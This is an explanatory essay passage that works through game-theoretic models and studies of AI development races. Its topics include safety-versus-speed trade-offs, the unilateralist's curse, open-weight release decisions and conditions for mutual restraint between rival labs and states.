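These figures depend heavily on μ, which sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, and nobody knows its value for AI, so they are not forecasts. Doubling μ to 2 lowers the risk in the table's first entry from 50% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about μ, beyond favouring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. They see more hope in reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

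### A hostile team against a milder one

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but real rivals may not fear each other equally. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, extends their no-information case to two unequal teams. Let μ = 1, and let the hostile team have an enmity of 1 and the milder team 0.5. Each team cuts its precautions until

chance of winning = f × (s_own − (1 − e_own) × s_rival)

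The left side is what a team loses by cutting safety slightly further, a loss that occurs only if it wins, because its own precautions don't matter otherwise. The bracket on the right is what the team gains by winning instead of losing. The factor f is the rate at which its chance of winning rises as it cuts safety. This rate equals the probability density of the difference in capability at the point where the two teams' scores are level. If g is the gap between the teams' safety levels, f is 1 − g.

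The milder team takes more precautions, so it wins only if it is more capable than the hostile team by at least g, which happens with probability (1 − g)²/2. Substituting this probability into the milder team's condition gives a safety level of 1 − 3g for the hostile team. The hostile team's condition then becomes 7g² − 10g + 1 = 0, so g is about 0.108.

| Teams | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
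|---|---|---|
| Two milder teams | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| One hostile, one milder | 0.675 and 0.784 | 28% |
| Two hostile teams | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |

In the mixed race, the hostile team wins about 60% of the time, and its AI then has a 32% chance of causing a disaster. The milder team wins the other 40%, with a 22% chance of disaster.

The milder team would take full precautions and accept no risk against a team like itself, but it accepts a 22% risk against the hostile team, even though its values have not changed. Full precautions would seldom protect anyone here, because the milder team would win only 23% of the time if it kept its safety at 1 while the hostile team chose 0.675. Losing would also be worse, because the hostile team's AI might cause a disaster. Winning would therefore be worth 0.66 more to the milder team than losing, compared with 0.5 more against a careful rival.

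If both teams took full precautions, the hostile team's expected payoff would rise from 0.41 to 0.50 and the milder team's from 0.52 to 0.75. However, the hostile team could then gain even more by taking fewer precautions, so the agreement would fail unless something made that team keep to it.

A mistaken fear has a similar effect. Suppose two milder teams each wrongly believe the other is hostile. Each expects the other to choose a safety level of 0.675, so it chooses 0.784 itself. The chance of disaster is then about 22%, although it would be zero if each knew the other's real intentions. Better information about intentions could remove this risk, but it would not help against a rival that really is hostile.

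### Enmity above 1

An enmity above 1 means an actor would prefer catastrophe to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out, but their no-information formula can be extended to it. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 2, each team's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Each team's expected payoff is then no better than if disaster were certain.

If enmity is below 1, each team wants the other to be careful, because a safe defeat is better than a disaster. If it is above 1, a team finds a careful rival more threatening than a reckless one, because the careful rival's victory is less likely to end in disaster. Such a team has no reason to share safety research and may have reason to sabotage its rival's. Warning it about the size of the danger would not persuade it to let the rival win safely, since by its own values it should prefer even certain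 catastrophe.

### Giving away part of the prize

Some enmity between rivals comes from the gains the winner can keep. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Each firm then has less to fear from losing, because some of the winner's gains go to things the loser also values.

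Suppose the two hostile teams have no information about capabilities, and each regards a donated prize as 20% worse than one it keeps, on a scale where disaster is 100% worse. By the formulas of Bova and colleagues, if both teams pledge 56% of the prize, their effective enmity halves to 0.5 and both take full precautions. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67 despite the donation.

This works only if firms believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues admit that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. Their model also assumes that the prize can be divided, but a promise to donate profits would do little to reassure a government that fears conquest.

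### Luck, secrecy and falling behind

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably a lead brings victory. A team that is 0.1 ahead of its only rival wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50. States generally take more risks as decisiveness rises, because when it is low they have little reason to give up safety for a lead that may not help them.

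Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. If states learn one another's capabilities, those with a large gap between them compete less, but closely matched states may cut corners drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. When luck matters more, closely matched rivals quickly become more careful, and openness is safer. Whether governments should want AI developers to reveal their progress may therefore depend on how predictable AI research is.

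One historical example concerns long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but weaker evidence for the model's other claim, that it leads racers to neglect safety, because a country can build missiles faster without building them less safely.

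Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each side's precautions then protect both, so each side takes fewer and relies more on the other's. For two hostile teams with μ = 1, no luck and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75% if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

A state that is behind in a race can also wait until it understands the technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state that is only moderately hostile to its rival, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable state that is slightly behind a bitter enemy is more dangerous, because it may gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead. Letting such a state catch up can lower the risk to everyone.

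They also find that safety research can backfire. In an invented example, two rivals use a weak version of a technology, which carries a 5% risk, because the powerful version carries a 30% risk. If researchers reduce the 30% to 15%, both rivals may switch to the powerful version, tripling the risk they run. Research has this effect when it makes the powerful version safe enough to tempt rivals but still riskier than the weak one. Further improvement would eventually bring the risk below the original 5%.

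Actors can even race to complete a project that none of them wants attempted. For a firm with the same payoffs as that government, +100 for success and −900 for catastrophe, a project with a 20% risk is worth 80 − 180 = −100, so the firm would rather nobody attempted it. But if a rival will attempt it anyway, at the same risk, and the rival's success would be worth nothing to the firm, then staying out is worth −180. If the firm can pre-empt the rival, trying to get there first is better, at −100.

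In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, large markets lead firms to race for a prize with negative expected value. The model also limits resources, so firms must divide a scarce supply between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed supply among more firms moves more of it into speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up its arrival, but the size of the market determines whether it becomes safer or more dangerous. Merging firms, regulating resources or having a cautious public developer enter the race can each help in some conditions, but a policy that works in a small market may do harm in a large one.

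### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play rival companies in an online race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, matched in pairs. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

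The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, or half of it after a tie. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants played Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The researchers detected no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, the only comparison of risk levels they had planned in advance. They added the 10% group later.

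The rules help explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred people so little. Even in that group, which had the highest maximum, a single Unsafe move is enough to win a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe. That move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from about £1.18 to almost £2.

Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin flip between almost nothing and a much larger sum. Their choices did not predict how often they played Unsafe. People who picked riskier gambles played Unsafe slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

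The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. When the race was about level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This is consistent with participants copying their rivals, but some pairs may have been more aggressive throughout. In the pre-registered analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

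The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of extra lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis also included each player's first move. After rounds in which the participant had played Unsafe, by contrast, players who were ahead appeared more likely to play Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Position in the race probably mattered more than personal taste for risk, but only in some situations.

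The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it cannot show how much risk the competition itself added. Only the winner was in danger, since the loser kept their earnings and no outsider could be hurt. In the race models, by contrast, a careless winner destroys everyone's prospects. The participants' choices are therefore poor evidence of how much risk they would impose on others.

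### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared them with the human participants over the first five rounds. People played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

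Claude Opus 5 responded far more sharply to the size of the setback risk than people did. It played Unsafe on nearly every move when the risk was low and on almost none when the risk was high. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but the rival's last move, the best predictor of human choices, was a weak predictor of the model's next move.

The effect of falling behind also varied with the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the researchers told it to act as a bold risk-taker, it played Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal came from the scoring, since a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same way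 in every position.

Instructions about risk had a much larger effect. Among the models given the full range of personalities, switching from very cautious to very bold raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human participants' choices of gamble had made almost no difference to how they played. This comparison does not show that language models are more sensitive to risk than people, because the models were following instructions about how to play, while the gambles measured preferences people already had.

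It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. That model was not among the seven, and the larger ones may do better. Even so, a model can make plausible moves without tracking the risk it is taking, so a low rate of Unsafe play is not enough to show that it accounted for the danger.

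## What happens when one actor can go ahead alone

Actors in a race take risks because of what their rivals might do, but an actor can also take a harmful step when nobody is competing and everyone involved wants the same thing. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

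### Shared goals and independent errors

In their model, any one of several actors can take some step alone, and all of them want it taken only if its true value to the common good, V, is above zero. None of them knows V. Each estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose the step is harmful and V is −1. An actor gets it wrong if its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors gets it wrong is

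1 − (1 − 0.159)^N

The chance that at least one actor takes the step is 29% for two actors, about 50% for four, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average. The step happens too often because the actor with the highest estimate decides. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

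The 58% figure assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all five made the same error, the risk would be 16%, the same as for one actor. If half the variance of each error were common to all five, the risk would be 41%. AI developers read much of the same research, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated.

### The same outcome without any error

Suppose three actors agree that a step carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The cautious one accepts a risk of up to 1%, the moderate one up to 5% and the bold one up to 20%. If each values success at 100, these thresholds imply that they value catastrophe at −9,900, −1,900 and −400. Going ahead is then worth −900 to the cautious actor, −100 to the moderate one and +50 to the bold one, so the bold actor goes ahead without having made any mistake.

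Pooling information works well against errors. If the five actors in the earlier example average their estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to about 0.45, and the chance that they wrongly go ahead falls from 58% to 1.3%. Pooling changes nothing for the three actors with different thresholds, because they already agree about the danger.

What an actor should learn from others' refusals also depends on why they refuse. If four equally well-informed colleagues with the same goals decline to act, an actor that believes it is safe to go ahead has good reason to suspect that it is mistaken. But if it knows that the others refuse only because they tolerate less risk, it learns nothing new about the danger from their refusal. An actor that wants to go ahead can therefore dismiss every warning by attributing it to a lower tolerance for risk.

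### Any one, a majority or everyone

The table below compares rules for five actors with the same goals, both when the step is harmful (V = −1) and when it is beneficial (V = +1).

| Rule | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 57.9% | 99.99% |
| One chosen actor decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 42.1% |
| All five average their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |

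Requiring unanimity almost eliminates the danger of a harmful step, but it blocks the beneficial one 58% of the time, because a single pessimist can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes, however, reflect national interests more than honest misjudgement.

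With different values and an agreed level of risk, a decision rule determines whose threshold applies to everyone.

| Agreed risk | Who favours the step | Any one may act | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | Moderate and bold | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% | Bold | Yes | No | No |
| 30% | Nobody | No | No | No |

At a 2% risk, the step is worth −100 to the cautious actor, +60 to the moderate one and +90 to the bold one. The total is +50, but the cautious actor's veto blocks it. Majority rule can fail in the other direction. At 4%, the payoffs are −300, +20 and +80, and the step passes by two votes to one although the total is −200. Adding up the payoffs would put the group's threshold at 2.4%, which none of the three rules produces. (This assumes that a gain of 100 means the same to each actor, which many economists and philosophers would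 dispute.)

Actors who refuse an irreversible step can reconsider it later. Suppose the five actors with shared goals reconsider the question each year and make new, independent errors. If any one of them may act alone, there is a 93% chance that somebody takes the harmful step within three years. If all five must agree, the beneficial step has an 81% chance of going ahead within three years, so the main drawback of requiring unanimity is delay. Both figures assume that the new errors are independent, however, and a state that vetoes a step for policy reasons may well do so every year.

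### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people acting for the common good become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

When one actor can go ahead alone, the simplest safeguard is for all the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. But they may not know who else could act, and they may still disagree after talking. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists have accidentally made a deadlier virus.

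Actors can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. An actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else has declined, so the actor should estimate the step's value on the assumption that all the others judged it harmful. In an example where good and bad steps are equally common, two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54 before acting, and four should each require at least 1. With four actors, this higher threshold lowers the chance that someone takes a step with V at −1 from 50% to 9%. A step with V at +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

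*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes that the unilateralist's curse affects every kind of actor. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational actors can manage it alone, but doubt that real people can do the calculation, which requires guessing how many others could act.

Their last remedy is to defer to the group on what to do while still believing whatever seems true, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would help, since it reduces five chances of error to one. More plausibly, people could follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act on how they imagine a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

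Laws work less well across borders. If each country follows only its own law, the country that views the step most favorably is the most likely to permit it.

Deference can also restrain a bold actor with unusual values, but it is harder for that actor to justify. A person who may have made a mistake can accept the group's verdict as probably better than their own. The bold actor would have to give up a step that really is worthwhile by its own values, so it needs another reason to comply, such as fairness, law or a promise that others will do the same for it.

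### Who votes, and whether the majority is right

A vote among those able to take the step may leave out the people who were most worried about it. Someone who thought a technology too dangerous may never have developed the ability to build it, which is one way optimists come to be over-represented among builders. In the example with an agreed risk of 10%, a vote of all three actors stops the step. If the cautious and moderate actors never acquired the technology, the bold actor is the only voter and the step goes ahead.

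Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone affected. If two of three capable actors favour a step but nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it, a two-to-one vote seems a poor justification for taking it. They also see a case for excluding an actor that intends to go ahead whatever the result of the vote, because it would influence the others without giving up anything. They leave the question open.

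The other main objection is that deference protects mistaken majorities. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with the clearance to do the same presumably thought a leak would be harmful, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them.

Suppose that in the model a step is beneficial (V = +1), but a prejudice that all five actors share lowers each actor's estimate by 2. A majority then approves the step only 3.1% of the time, while at least one of the five goes ahead 58% of the time. Voting cancels errors that differ between actors but not errors they share, so an actor willing to go ahead alone is useful when everyone is too pessimistic in the same way.

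Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history. People may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, or past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action helped them. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already follow this advice without realising it. If their ordinary tendency to conform cancels the curse, a deliberate rule of conformity makes less sense. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also uses the historical record to defend unilateral action.

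This is a good argument against a general habit of deference. It is much weaker for steps that could cause a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to record a unilateral decision that ended humanity. Ellsberg's leak, by contrast, could have done only limited damage if he had been wrong.

### Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes an irreversible choice for everyone. Supporters of open models accept that the choice is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies also signed, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Microsoft and Nvidia have since warned that once weights are published, a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the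 security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

Irreversibility matters most when the developer has a reversible alternative, such as offering the model as an online service. Suppose publishing has the payoffs used earlier, +100 if the model is safe and −900 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is positive only if the risk is below 10%. Hosting is worth 70 if the model is safe and −90 if it is dangerous, because the developer can shut down a dangerous model after a tenth of the damage. Publishing is then better than hosting only if the risk is below about 3.6%.

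The danger a release adds depends on what is already public, so the first developer to publish at each level of capability makes the most important decision. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in a test of practical biology knowledge that could be misused. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to limit access to such knowledge.

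In 2026, two developers treated advanced hacking ability differently. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after announcing that model, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had strong hacking abilities and lacked meaningful safeguards, but noted that it could help defenders too. As a precaution, Z.ai had spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

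This may be a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which Z.ai went ahead because it underestimated the danger. Z.ai may instead have correctly judged the danger to be small, tolerated more of it, or expected a larger commercial gain. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor that sells access to closed models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly measured how long a closed developer's restraint can delay others' access to a capability. In July 2026, it found that the best open model matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

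Whether a delay is useful depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a closed release in which sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to obtain a comparable model by other means, such as theft, and ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. Publishing at the start would have given access to the other 39% and 50% as well, and to nearly all opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. These rates are illustrative, and Commey finds that withholding, publishing and giving defenders a head start can each be best under different assumptions.

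A head start helps only if defenders install their protections before attackers get the model. In Commey's model, if defenders take six months on average to install them, two weeks of early access would be enough 7% of the time, and five months would be enough 48% of the time.

The companies argue in their letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can be stolen or fail unnoticed, and that relying on a few providers creates weak points. The Hugging Face attack supports part of this. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked like it was meant for hacking, so the company ran an earlier GLM model on its own machines. Openness about research may also slow a race, as it does in Gan's model when labs publish every finding.

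Critics of publishing model weights want a limit based on what a model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and opposes promises to publish weights regardless of the risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

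These positions follow business interests to some extent. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, earns money by controlling access to its models. OpenAI fits the pattern less well, since it signed even though most of its models are closed. Commey shows that self-interest can distort the choice to withhold or publish, because withholding protects a developer's revenue and publishing can undercut a competitor while others suffer the harm from misuse.

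Better evidence could settle part of the dispute, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and defenders install fixes, both of which Commey lists among the quantities nobody has measured. But evidence could not settle how much weight to give freedom from government control, which is central to the case against restrictions in Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*. Even if every American developer agreed on a limit, a laboratory elsewhere could still publish a more dangerous model. American chip controls may slow the training of such a model, but Commey notes that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

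### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Economists have studied a similar problem in proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a cost of around $8 billion a year, which a single determined country could pay. If countries act independently, the one that wants the most cooling sets the level for all. Weitzman calls that country the "free driver" because the problem it creates is the reverse of free-riding, in which everyone does too little.

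The countries in Weitzman's model want different amounts of cooling and know what they want, so they resemble the actors with different thresholds. Each unit of cooling above the amount a country wants causes it a loss of λ, and each unit below causes a loss of 1 − λ. Weitzman proves that the level with the lowest total loss is also the one that voting would select if any increase needed a share λ of the votes and any decrease needed 1 − λ. He suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, which makes λ three-quarters.

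For example, suppose five equally populous countries want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 degree of cooling. If the last country acts alone, it imposes 1 degree on everyone, and the losses add up to 2.1. Under the three-quarters rule, the countries settle on 0.2 degrees, because four of the five support going from 0 to 0.2 but only three support going on to 0.4. The losses then add up to 0.5.

Open weights have a similar free driver, since the developer willing to publish the most capable model determines what everyone can download. But publishing weights is harder to reverse than cooling the planet with particles, which do not stay in the air. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth's surface by about half a degree, and the effect lasted little more than a year or two. A country would have to keep spraying to maintain the cooling, so others could press it to stop, and most of the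 cooling would fade if it did. Published weights last without any further effort, and the quarter of voters who could order less cooling under Weitzman's rule could not order fewer copies.

His rule also assumes that voters know how much of the technology they want. Voters who misjudge a model's danger could approve its release by a three-quarters majority and discover their mistake only afterwards. Requiring a larger majority would help protect against mistakes that differ from voter to voter, but much less against a mistake that nearly all voters share.

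## When rivals hold back without an authority to make them

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh open their paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why it is so hard for rivals to stop together when each would like to.

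In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves little because most of the risk comes from its rivals. Rivals that watch each other might do better, since each can hold back on the condition that the other keeps doing the same.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

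In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and its worst outcome is to hold back while the other side races. The two differ in what the state wants most, which is to race alone in a prisoner's dilemma and for nobody to race in a trust dilemma.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when one turns into the other. It assumes that two equally capable sides compete, that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The table applies this analysis to a government that values success at +100, defeat at −100 and catastrophe at −900.

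| Risk of catastrophe | Neither races | Only this government races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +50 | −45 | −140 |
| 15% | 0 | −50 | −135 | −220 |

When the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the government would most like to race alone, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, but at 15% it would rather nobody raced. Its preference changes at 10%, which is its ordinary risk threshold, B / (B + L), where B is the benefit of victory and L is the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as victory is good, the threshold would be 1%.

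The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that restraint can't last unless the risk of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because nobody can retaliate against a country that has won by secretly building a safe superintelligence. But 50% is the right threshold only if the harm from catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of victory.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the racers' own premises that they face a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the builders lost control of the superintelligence, they would face something stronger than any army, and if they kept control, they could overthrow their own government. A state that cares above all about its survival should therefore prefer that nobody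 builds superintelligence. But a government that wanted dominance more than security, or thought it could avoid all three dangers, might still prefer to race while its rivals held back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race that can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x of arriving first, which is below one half. Accelerating alone gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and a trust dilemma if it is less.

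For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Accelerating alone then gains an actor 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the actors face a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is 10 and a trust dilemma if it is 30.

### How much trust restraint needs

A trust dilemma makes restraint possible, but each side must be confident enough that the other will hold back. The more dangerous both sides believe AI to be, the less confident they need to be. The government in the table above would need to be at least 90% sure of its rival's restraint at an 11% risk, 63% sure at 15%, and 26% sure at 30%.

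Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. In another, much less encouraging example, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

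The threat of a future race can help. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game played over many rounds, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive in any round and each country accelerates for good once the other has done so. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with a gain of 16 and a cost of 10, and suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round. A country that breaks ranks gets its advantage only if AGI arrives before the other responds, so its expected gain is 0.8. It also brings on a race that costs it 10. Restraint would hold unless the chance of arrival exceeded 62.5% a round. (This leaves out any extra profits from accelerating before AGI arrives.)

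Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that restraint could survive near the end of the race, when a few months' lead might be decisive and either side could break out quickly. In the repeated game, a high chance that transformative AI arrives in any given round also undermines restraint, because a threat to race later deters little when the AI may arrive before anyone can carry out the threat.

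### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In these games a country chooses between two speeds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from 0, a complete pause, to 1, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a risk of catastrophe that stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits forever.

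A firm's profits grow by α for each unit of its own progress and shrink by β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β. Suppose α is 50%, β is 30%, and a firm at full speed makes one unit of progress a year. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 20% a year. If safety research advances by 0.6 units a year and both firms slow to match it, each firm's profits grow by 12% a year.

Pacing together therefore lowers each firm's growth by 8 percentage points a year, and is worthwhile if it avoids a hazard of more than 8% a year. A firm that paces while its rival races loses more, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Its growth is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points lower than if it raced too. These two losses of growth set the boundaries between the three regions.

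| Hazard | In the example | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 8% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cut-offs | 8% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If firms discount future profits at 25% a year and the hazard is 15%, both would earn about 54% more by pacing. Yet a firm facing a rival that always races should race too. When the hazard is above 20%, the leading firm would rather hold back for a while and lose some of its lead than keep running the risk.

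Faster safety research favours pacing because firms don't have to slow down as much. If g rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 4% and 10%. But if the hazard rises gradually with distance, racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

Patience matters when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. Fudenberg and Koh convert a rising hazard into an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing equally unattractive. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points each year of racing. With a discount rate of 25%, the effective hazard is 9.6% a year and pacing is possible. With a discount rate of 50%, it is 5.1% and the firms race.

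Restraint also has to start early, because a pause does not remove the danger from systems that are already too advanced. Firms still face the hazard until safety research catches up. In the example with a 15% hazard, two equally advanced firms would not pause if safety research needed more than about 22 months to catch up.

The public could still be poorly protected. At a hazard of 5% a year, these firms race, even though racing brings a 39% chance of catastrophe within ten years. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to society. Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. At the 15% hazard, firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing.

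### Hidden progress

In the case described so far, each firm sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new systems stay hidden until deployment. A firm can then pretend to pace while building a lead, and its rival finds out too late to take that lead away.

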